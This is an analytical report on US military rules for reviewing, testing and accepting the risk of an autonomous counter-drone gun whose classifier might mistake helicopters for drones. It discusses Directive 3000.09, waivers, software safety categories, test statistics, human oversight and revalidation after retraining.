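| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits | The weapon keeps to the time and area the commander intends, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using it take account of the risk to them | No separate item |
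| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and controls are easy to understand and switch off |
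| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The first round of review deals mostly with designs and plans, and the second with evidence. For an unsupervised gun, the reviewers would have to consider the danger to helicopters explicitly in the first round. In the second, they would consider it mainly through the test results, which must be good enough given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

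Two of these requirements leave room for interpretation. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment need not mean control of each shot, and a commander's decision about where and when to switch the gun on might be enough. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but neither the directive nor the technical safety standard gives a figure for an acceptable level.

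The first round also comes fairly late, because formal development begins only after the preliminary design review or, on a major programme, at Milestone B. Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work. A laboratory could therefore build and test an unsupervised gun before any of the three officials had considered it. Helicopter crews near the test range would depend on the ordinary safety acceptance. The gun would need the second approval before operational use, even as a prototype.

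### How the review fits with the safety signatures

The senior approvals are "supplementary" to other requirements, so an unsupervised gun would still need the ordinary safety acceptances. The three reviewers approve a weapon for a kind of use, while an acquisition official accepts one hazard in one configuration, and either the reviewers or the official can block the gun. The reviewers must verify that its safety features minimise failures, but the directive doesn't require them to look at the hazard ratings or the signed acceptances. They could therefore approve the gun without knowing that its risk to helicopters depends on a no-fly corridor.

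The review also limits which risks commanders may accept. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an autonomous weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. Suppose the gun is in its supervised mode, its crew is exhausted, and the base commander wants to leave it running unattended until morning. The gun was exempt only because someone could stop it, so leaving it unattended requires the three officials' approval. The commander can't replace that approval by signing a risk worksheet, even if the decision looks like an ordinary operational risk to weigh against the chance of a drone attack. A large enough change to a weapon the officials have already approved also requires a new review.

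### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the whole senior review. Only the reviewers themselves, the vice chairman and the three under secretaries, may request a waiver. A service therefore needs only one of them to make the request. If two reviewers approved the gun and the third refused, either of the two could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The directive doesn't define an urgent need or set an end date for a waiver.

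A waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, or the need for ordinary safety acceptance. But three officials outside the gun's programme would no longer check that the tests were good enough.

Little is publicly known about how often the department has used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense. It is unclear whether any had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch reported that an official told civil society groups in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual weapons. That October another official would not tell DefenseScoop which systems had been through the review or were going through it (Vincent 2023). The department does not seem to have published a count since.

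If no weapon needed the review in its first seven years, the spokesperson's statement is consistent with three explanations. The services may not have been building weapons that require it, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. Programmes may also have chosen designs that would stay exempt, in which case the review influenced weapons without ever taking place.

The U.S. Congress now gets more information than the public. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The same rule applies to any directive that replaces this one.

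The law doesn't let the committees block a waiver, and an unattended gun could be in use for a month before they heard about it. But they could question officials or restrict funding. The department must also estimate in the notice how long the waiver will last, which the directive doesn't require. Under an earlier law, the committees receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the 2026 act adds legal reviews to that report.

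### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the previous administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The previous revision had come after ten years, when the department's own rules required one.

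The update does not seem to be public. The Department of War still listed the January 2023 version in mid-August, and no revised text appears to have come out by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have issued a version without publishing it. Either way, the 2023 directive is the latest public version, and nobody outside government can say what the update changes. Congress should learn of any change, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain it.

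Under the memorandum, the update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a vendor from quietly replacing the gun's classifier, although approving a new version is not the same as accepting its risk.

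Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable", but that clause is about free speech, privacy and civil liberties, not the use of force. Commanders' duties when they use autonomous weapons come from other rules, including the 2023 directive, which requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

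The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods of testing AI for national security. The directive was due a month earlier, even though it might need to rely on those methods.

The update will also have to deal with new organisations. Under the 2023 text, the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies design and test autonomous weapons and submit them for review. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A planning memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command develops its own weapons, someone will have to be responsible for submitting them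 for review.

### Friendly fire and the case for speed

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth questions about the update. Gallego (2026) asks how the new directive will prevent friendly fire against American troops, and how the department will limit the danger if it shortens testing or reduces human judgment. He also worries that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or local civilians, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. At the base, an enemy might try to make the gun shoot down one of the host country's helicopters. An error rate measured on ordinary flights would be a poor guide to that risk, because the enemy would choose the conditions.

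The administration argues that delay is dangerous too. In the memorandum, the White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents for holding back adoption while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It expects AI to protect American troops and make attacks more precise and less harmful to civilians. Hegseth told officers in September that Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". In November he issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The gun is one of these weapons, and troops at a base under attack would want it soon.

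Neither side has much evidence about the senior review itself. If no weapon had needed it by 2019, it can't have delayed many weapons or prevented many accidents before then. The ordinary testing that every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must undergo probably takes far more time and finds far more faults than the review does. Gallego's question about compressed testing therefore matters more than whether three officials keep their veto. Testing could also shrink without any change to the directive. The Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

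A supplier may also have its own view of whether a weapon is reliable enough. Before the memorandum, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because its chief executive considered the best current systems too unreliable. In response, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, and the dispute went to court. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, which leaves the government to judge reliability.

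Some critics want the update to cover more systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Gallego also asks about friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations, not only by weapons that fire themselves. The same concern applies to the original gun, which is exempt because the soldier makes the final decision. If the soldier nearly always trusts the classifier's label, the classifier has in practice chosen the target.

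Congress could settle part of the argument by putting the senior review into law, as a draft defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would do. If the bill became law in that form, the department could no longer drop the review by rewriting its own directive. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The department would have to collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

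## Why is a learned component hard to rate?

Assigning a risk level requires a probability, and nobody can look up the probability that a trained classifier will mistake a helicopter for a drone. The ratings of the base-defence gun are based on an assumed rate of one such mistake per 1,000 friendly passes. Engineers would have to run trials to get such a figure.

The trigger lock is easier to rate because its parts wear out, so the manufacturer can run a few hundred locks until they break and compare the results with records from similar devices. Software doesn't wear out. A fixed classifier normally gives the same label every time it receives the same radar and camera data, so its error rate measures how often it receives data that it mislabels, which depends on the traffic and weather around the base as much as on the classifier. MIL-STD-882E, the US system safety standard, therefore rules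 out historical data as a basis for the failure probability of a single software function.

Some analysts assume that the software will fail. According to a 2018 briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, they typically set the probability of software failure to 1 in a fault tree, a diagram of how separate failures combine to cause a mishap. For the gun, this would mean assuming that the classifier labels every helicopter a drone. If the soldier and the lock performed as before, the expected number of shootings over ten years would be 5. The no-fly corridor would reduce it to 0.5, which is still a High risk. This forecast is far too pessimistic, but it shows how much the gun's rating depends on trusting the classifier.

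### Where the errors fall

Engineers can read ordinary software line by line and use automated tools to check that tests have exercised each decision in it. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) explains that engineers can't examine a trained model this way. A neural network's code is mostly repeated arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from the numbers it acquired in training. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on weapons for the US Navy, add that testing every possible input is impossible for some designs and would take too long for nearly all the others. Even for small grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

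The errors also tend to cluster. Suppose that 2 per cent of friendly passes happen in fog, and that the classifier makes all its errors in fog. If it averages one error in 1,000 passes, its error rate is one in 20 in fog and zero in clear weather. Based on the average rate, the chance of a shooting on a night with forty helicopters and a working lock was one in 50,000. If that night is foggy, the chance is one in 1,000, even if the soldier checks labels as well in fog as in clear weather.

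An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. If it discovers that a drone flying just behind a helicopter makes the classifier mislabel the helicopter, the error rate in the next attack could be close to 100 per cent. Evaluators can use weather records to estimate how often a base will have fog, but they have no comparable data on how often an enemy will find a trick that works.

### Software control categories

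The standard replaces a software failure probability with a judgement about how much control the software has. Smith described the method in 2012 as four steps. A team starts with a known hazard, assigns the software to one of five control categories, and combines that category with the severity of the mishap to get a "software criticality index". The index determines how rigorously the programme must analyse and test the software. Last, the team checks whether the programme has done that work. The table shows the results for a mishap that could kill someone.

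| Control category | Example | Required work | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can reliably intervene before a mishap | The gun fires by itself, too quickly for anyone to stop it | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | The gun fires by itself after a delay in which the soldier can stop it | The same | High |
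| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: a person or another system completes the command, or the software informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The soldier fires, and the gun has a trigger lock and a second way to identify aircraft | The same, but without analysis of code | Serious |
| 4. Influential: the operator gets safety-related information but need not act on it to avoid a mishap | A program suggests when to clean the camera | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
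| 5. No safety impact | A program counts spare tyres | None | Not a safety matter |

The gun's classifier is probably in category 3 or 2. The case for category 3 is that the soldier has to complete the command by firing, and the lock uses a transponder signal that doesn't come from the classifier. But category 3 requires several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. If the soldier's screen shows only the word "drone", the soldier has no independent information, so the lock is the only real safeguard. Showing the camera image too would strengthen the case for category 3, at least in daylight. Nagy and Sivapragasam consider category 3 the safest one possible for software that provides safety-critical information about a potentially fatal hazard. They warn that learned components often don't qualify for it because nothing else in the system examines the same data.

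The difference matters because category 2 requires analysis of the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam think a programme probably couldn't complete all the category 2 tasks for a learned function. Under the US standard, the classifier's contribution would then be a High risk. The programme manager would have to pay for the missing work, which may not help if nobody knows how to do it, or seek acceptance of the risk. Unless the service had approved different tasks, the gun would need the top acquisition official's signature, however well it performed in trials.

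That seems a reasonable default for a weapon nobody can analyse, but a programme could avoid it by taking the tasks literally. Its engineers could inspect the few hundred lines of code that run the neural network, find no mistakes and record the code analysis as complete. The inspection would show that the arithmetic was correct, but not how the network handles helicopters in fog. Even a programme that does all the work properly has to reassess the hazard's overall risk afterwards. It would have better reasons to trust the software but might still have no probability for the hazard.

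The required tasks also cover requirements, architecture, design and code, but they don't specifically cover the training data, which largely determine what a classifier can recognise. A 2023 briefing published by NDIA noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) lists AI among the subjects for a future edition. Mutuel, who works in the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command, thinks the Army's current safety requirements probably don't suit AI-enabled systems. Her office has begun revising its own software safety rules.

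Her concerns include whether the training data cover the dangerous cases, whether the test model is independent of the training model, and how far developers may prune a network. Pruning removes parts of a model so that it runs faster or on a smaller computer. If the developer pruned the gun's classifier to fit the computer on its mount, the classifier might no longer recognise one rare type of helicopter, even if its average accuracy barely changed.

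Until better methods exist, Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend reducing the software's control or the severity of the possible mishap. The lock reduces the software's control. Ammunition that burns out below the helicopter route would make a hit less likely but no less severe, because a hit could still kill the crew.

### How many clean passes are enough?

Testing can produce a probability for the classifier, but a low one takes a great many tests. Suppose it labels n helicopters correctly in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the highest error rate that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

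(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

In Smith's earlier example, 577 trials without a failure gave a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/577, or 0.0052, on the failure rate.

To support the figure of one error in 1,000, the gun needs about 3,000 passes without an error, or three years of normal traffic at the base. One error during the trial raises the requirement to about 4,700 passes. The classifier also has to be much more accurate than the required rate to have a good chance of succeeding in the trial. If its true error rate is exactly one in 1,000, it will complete 3,000 passes without an error only one time in 20. At one in 10,000, it will do so about three times in four.

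The whole gun is much harder to test. With the lock but no corridor, its risk falls from High to Serious only if it shoots down fewer than one helicopter in 10 million passes. Showing that directly would take about 30 million passes without a shootdown, or 30,000 years at this base.

Programmes avoid such numbers by testing the parts separately and multiplying the results. About 3,000 clean passes support the classifier's one in 1,000, 60 correct decisions in a row support the soldier's one in 20, and 300 successful activations support the lock's one in 100. Multiplied together, these give one shooting in 2 million passes after only 3,360 tests, whereas a direct test would need 6 million. Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the parts fail independently, which may not be true in fog. (Strictly, multiplying three 95 per cent bounds doesn't give another 95 per cent bound either.)

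The passes also have to be independent and varied. A helicopter that circles the gun 3,000 times on a sunny afternoon provides much less evidence than 3,000 ordinary flights. If 2 per cent of 3,000 varied passes take place in fog, that is only 60 passes, and 60 passes without an error can't rule out an error rate of one in 20 in fog.

### Simulation and staged fielding

A simulator can fill some of these gaps. At one second per pass, one computer could simulate 30 million passes in almost a year, and 350 computers could do it in about a day. Engineers could also simulate fog, damaged transponders and unfamiliar helicopters as often as they wanted. However, the result would apply to simulated helicopters. If the simulator misrepresents how fog scatters light, more runs will repeat the mistake. Simulation is probably more useful for finding the conditions in which the classifier fails than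 for proving a very low error rate. Testers can then fly real helicopters in those conditions and check whether the classifier labels them as it did in simulation.

Staged fielding adds real data without at first exposing helicopters to fire. Ten bases could install the gun unloaded and compare its labels with flight records. In six months they would record about 5,000 friendly passes. If the gun mislabeled none of them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about one in 1,700. The bases could then load the guns but keep the corridors closed until they had collected more data. A fleet of 200 guns would record 200,000 passes a year, enough to learn a lot about the classifier. But recording 30 million passes would still take 150 years, and a new version of the software could make much of the earlier evidence obsolete.

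The units that receive the guns would have to collect these data. Mutuel expects such units to become responsible for monitoring AI systems, and the Army to combine technical and operational risks instead of treating them separately. These changes would suit a classifier whose error rate depends on where a commander puts it. They would also make it less clear who should sign, because the acquisition official would be relying on evidence from units outside the programme, and the commander would be accepting a risk that the unit was still measuring.

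### How often do people catch the machine's errors?

The gun's rating also depends on the soldier missing only one classifier error in 20. Experiments on people who supervise machines suggest that this is optimistic.

One problem is that the errors are rare, and people are more likely to miss rare things. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. A mislabelled helicopter would appear in only one in 1,000 of the gun's friendly passes.

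People also follow a machine that is usually right. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 80 students on a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid. When the aid did not flag an event that needed a response, the students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

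People miss more of an automatic monitor's failures when they have other duties. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993 that volunteers caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, they caught only about a third if the monitor's reliability was constant, and about four in five if its reliability kept changing, perhaps because they trusted the monitor less.

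None of these people were soldiers defending a base, and a trained crew might do better. But the experiments lasted hours rather than months, and nobody was attacking. The percentages don't apply directly to the gun, but they make a miss rate of 5 per cent hard to accept without evidence from the crew itself.

The rating is sensitive to how often the soldier misses an error. With the lock and the corridor, the expected number of shootings over ten years was 0.0005, a Serious risk. If the soldier misses one error in ten instead of one in 20, the number doubles to 0.001 and the risk becomes High. At Wolfe's miss rate of 30 per cent, it would be 0.003. One soldier's tiredness could therefore determine which level of official may accept the risk.

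The base can make the soldier at the screen a better safeguard by assigning them no other duties. The programme could also redesign the screen so that the soldier identifies the aircraft from the camera image before the classifier's label appears. That would make the soldier's judgement more independent, but it would add a second or two when a drone is approaching.

### Arguing that a learned component is safe

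No single test is enough to rate a learned component, so safety engineers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for doing this. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it.

The first stage determines how low the classifier's error rate must be, given the rest of the system. If the whole gun may shoot down no more than one helicopter in 10 million passes, and the soldier and lock perform as assumed, the classifier may make at most one error in 5,000 passes. The engineers must account for human supervision, including people's tendency to trust automation too much. If the soldier misses 30 per cent of errors, the classifier's limit tightens to one in 30,000, and the number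 of error-free passes needed to support it rises from 15,000 to 90,000.

In the second stage, engineers turn this into requirements they can test on the model. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must detect pedestrians near a crossing. They translate this into a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. A requirement for the gun might specify how far away the classifier must be able to recognise each type of helicopter, in clear air and in fog.

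The third stage covers data. The developer would need recordings of every helicopter type in every kind of weather the gun will face, and would set some aside for later checks. In the fourth stage, the developer trains and tests the model, and in the fifth, engineers verify it against the requirements. The sixth stage is installing the model in the gun and testing them together. If the model fails in fog at the fifth stage, the team may have to return to the third and collect more recordings, or even change the requirements.

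AMLAS would fill much of the gap that the US standard leaves around training data. It applies mainly to models trained before use on labelled examples, like the gun's classifier, and helps less with a weapon that learns in service. It also covers only the learned component. The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside AMLAS, for example from existing standards, the performance of the system being replaced, or experts and users. An excellent AMLAS case could show that the classifier meets its limit of one error in 5,000, but someone would still have to decide whether one helicopter in 10 million passes is acceptable.

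People who write a safety case can also believe it too easily. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working for the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, try to prevent this by having engineers write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the classifier called three helicopters drones. Others only weaken the support for it, such as the discovery that one crew flew every test. The engineers then answer each defeater with new evidence or change the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that converting the remaining doubts into a numerical level of confidence is still a research topic. This is a serious limitation for an official who needs a probability to find the right cell in the matrix.

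Mutuel recommends supplementing the Army's methods with another technique, system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts look for dangerous actions, including those that occur when every component works as designed. It can be dangerous to take an action, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time. At the base, the soldier might fire at a helicopter, fail to fire at a drone, fire so late that debris falls on the runway, or keep firing as a helicopter crosses behind the drone. Continuing to fire could kill the helicopter's crew even if the classifier labelled both aircraft correctly. The analysis produces requirements and test cases but no error rate, and Mutuel doesn't consider it a complete solution.

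### American test guidance and practice

The Pentagon has a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, which is the testing engineers do while they are still building a system. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists it with the date 27 February 2025. A separate instruction from December 2024 covers operational testing, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions. Programmes must follow an instruction, whereas a guidebook is mainly advice.

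The department's binding policies also have gaps, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) called for the department to update them. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found that two department-wide policies lacked specific processes to make programmes use leading test practices, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and using feedback from users. The services' own policies generally added little. These gaps probably matter more for a classifier than for a gun barrel, because testers who arrive late may find that nobody recorded helicopters in fog, and the developer may then have to retrain the model.

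In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI projects follow the Pentagon's broader guidance on "responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out the guidance's six basic tenets, which include oversight and testing. The auditors surveyed one official from each of ten projects, some of them for automatic target recognition. The department reported 378 uses of AI at the time. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

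These numbers don't show that four in ten Pentagon AI projects are unsafe. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, the true share of projects with unaligned requirements could be from about 12 to 74 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The six teams that identified risks may have been the more careful ones, since a team that doesn't look for hazards won't report any.

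The tenets are not binding either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, although the department has signalled that programmes should follow them. The division that helps staff apply them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The department accepted recommendations to address the shortage and clarify how its AI oversight forum works, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

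For the gun, the answer about monitoring is probably the most worrying. Trials of a few thousand passes can't establish a very low error rate, so the programme would depend on the bases to count the classifier's mistakes once the gun was in service. If nobody has that job, the first recorded error may be the gun shooting down a helicopter.

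## What happens to an accepted risk when the system changes?

An acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration, use and environment. Karen Gill (2012), a consultant, set out this rule in *ESOH Risk Acceptance Requirements and Scenarios*, a conference briefing on the US system safety standard. Retraining the base-defence gun's classifier or moving the gun to a snowy coast could invalidate the acceptance, though the signed form in the database would look the same.

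The rules are less clear about how much worse a risk has to get before someone must accept it again. Gill tells programmes to obtain a new acceptance if field reports show that a hazard's risk level has risen. The standard itself, as quoted by the reference site AcqNotes, covers any known hazard whose risk turns out to be higher or lower than previously recognised. With the trigger lock and the no-fly corridor, the gun has 0.0005 expected shootings over ten years. If field reports raised that estimate to 0.0009, the risk would be higher but still Serious, so only the standard's wording would require a new signature.

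Like the Air Force's 2014 procedure, Gill's briefing allows a temporary acceptance so that equipment can stay in use while the programme installs a fix. For equipment already in service, the commander's decision about a Serious or High risk in effect counts as the users' agreement or refusal. A base commander who keeps the gun switched on after learning of such a risk has therefore agreed to it on the users' behalf, but only acquisition officials can formally accept it.

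### The retesting rule

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" testing of any change made to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon after its first operational tests, to confirm that critical safety features still work as well as before. The rule applies even to the gun, which is exempt from the senior review. Testers must use the best methods the department has, with automated tools where feasible, and look for new operating states, which are conditions of the weapon such as searching, tracking or ready to fire. At the direction of the Pentagon's operational test office, each new or altered state gets its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

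This suits conventional software better than a classifier. If engineers let the gun go straight from tracking to firing, the change would be obvious from a list of its states. Retraining the classifier adds no state. The gun still searches, tracks, labels and waits for the soldier, but it may label different aircraft as drones. Only the general duty to do "appropriate" testing then applies, and a programme could interpret that narrowly and check only that the trigger lock still works.

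The service that owns the weapon must monitor it for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests. The duty to accept the risk again after those tests comes from the safety standard, not the retesting rule, so a programme needs its own procedure to get the testers' results to the person who accepts the risk.

A weapon that has passed the senior review may need another review after certain changes, including changes to its algorithms, missions, environments or targets, or to the countermeasures an enemy is likely to use.

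### What counts as a change?

A programme that only compares software versions would miss at least half of the changes in this table.

| Change | Example | Would a check of the software version reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (the numbers a network acquires in training) | The developer retrains the classifier | Yes |
| New training data | The developer adds recordings of a new drone | Only after retraining |
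| New settings | The base lowers the threshold for calling something a drone | Only if the check includes settings |
| New theatre | The gun moves from a desert to a snowy coast | No |
| New enemy tactic | Drones fly close behind helicopters | No |
| New users | A less experienced crew takes over the screen | No |

Retraining counts as a change even if the developer alters nothing else. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers of AI systems, notes that training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs.

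Changing a setting can matter as much as installing a new model. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 300. If the base kept the lower threshold for the gun's whole life, the expected number of shootings, even with the lock and the corridor, would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.0017, and the risk would go from Serious to High.

The US Navy's underwater target recognition software came from work on uniform seabeds with little marine life, according to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals from small companies. In coastal waters, the software struggled to tell targets from the clutter that marine life creates. A safety case is limited in a similar way. Hawkins and colleagues tie it to a given environment, so a safety case for use in the desert doesn't cover use on the coast.

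A change in enemy tactics is probably the hardest to notice. AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life Cycle Risk* reproduces the safety standard's list of things to watch throughout a system's life. The list is open-ended, and it includes hardware, software, users, missions and mishap data, but not enemy tactics. The first person to learn of a new tactic may be an intelligence officer who doesn't know that a hazard rating depends on it.

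### An update that is better on average

Suppose the developer retrains the gun's classifier and halves its average error rate, from one in 1,000 friendly passes to one in 2,000. For one rare type of helicopter, which makes 2 per cent of the passes, the rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If r is the new rate for all the other types, then

0.02 × 1/100 + 0.98 × r = 1/2,000, so r ≈ 1/3,270.

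The risk to the other crews has fallen by more than two-thirds, while crews of the rare type now face ten times the risk. The rare type accounts for 40 per cent of the errors, but it makes so few passes that the average risk still falls.

The risk level doesn't show the problem either. With the lock and the corridor, the total expected number of shootings over ten years falls from 0.0005 to 0.00025, while the expected number of the rare type rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001. All four figures are in the Remote band, so the risk stays Serious after the update, even if the team lists the rare type as a separate hazard.

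The difference could be important on a particular night. If the rare type is the one that carries the wounded, and forty of them fly past with the corridor open, the chance of a shooting is

40 × 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. With the old classifier, it was one in 50,000.

An ordinary trial could easily miss this. Among 3,000 randomly chosen passes, about 60 would involve the rare type, and the chance that the classifier labels all 60 correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 per cent. A trial of 300 passes by the rare type alone would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one error. It would be cheaper to run both versions on the same stored recordings and list every helicopter that only the old one labelled correctly. With 1,000 recordings of each type, the list would contain nine or ten of the rare type and hardly any of the others.

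The update is a new configuration with a Serious risk, so a programme executive officer should decide again whether to accept the risk, and should accept it only if someone who represents the rare type's crews agrees. Base commanders also need the error rate for each type. Refusing the update leaves the total risk twice as high as it need be, but installing it shifts risk onto one group of crews, and the officer has to judge which is fairer because testing can't determine that.

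The programme might avoid the choice by having the gun call something a drone only if both versions agree. The error rate would then be no higher than the old version's 1 in 1,000 for the rare type, and no higher than the new version's 1 in 3,270 for the other types. But the gun would miss every drone that either version failed to recognise.

### Ways to keep an acceptance current

The strictest method is to repeat all the original tests and signatures for every update. This gives an official a chance to notice the rare type of error, if the form lists errors by type. The main drawback is the time it takes. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push* complained that AI moves too fast for an authorisation that takes 18 months by itself. The November 2026 guidance that Vincent describes also requires officials to record delays in requests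 to use counter-drone weapons as a risk.

Retraining can now take only days. In an exercise in late 2023, the Navy cut the time for updating target recognition on underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Verdict reported that the five companies involved were due to receive production contracts. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal for software that would let mine-hunting drones learn to recognise new mines in days, for use in the Strait of Hormuz (Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*). If the gun's developer could retrain in five days but approval took six months, the newest classifier at the base would always be at least six months behind the enemy's drones.

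Automated regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, can finish in minutes. The Department of Defense test manual calls for as much automation as possible and for a separate set of test data that developers never see. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, requires operational testers to accept validated automated results as evidence if they are realistic enough. Most of the cost is in collecting and labelling the recordings the tests use. The tests can't find an error that none of the recordings triggers, and they don't cover the soldier or the lock.

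Repeated attempts weaken such tests. If the test set has only 60 recordings of the rare type, a classifier with an error rate of one in 100 has a 55 per cent chance of passing without an error. A developer who submits three such versions whose errors are unrelated has a 91 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

An official could also accept a range of future versions in advance, so that updates within agreed limits would need no new signature. For the gun, the limits might require that the sensors, lock, screen and threshold stay the same, and that the error rate be at most one in 1,000 for every helicopter type. The update described above would exceed that limit for the rare type, although it would meet a limit on the average error rate.

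For cyber risk, the Pentagon already allows an official to approve an ongoing process of testing and monitoring instead of a single release, which it calls continuous authorisation. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* says programmes should design automated cyber tests to support this as far as practicable. The safety standard has no obvious equivalent, because it requires the government to keep on file the configuration on which each risk acceptance was based. To take the same approach to safety risk, a programme would probably have to define the configuration as the training process plus the tests, and get its military service to agree.

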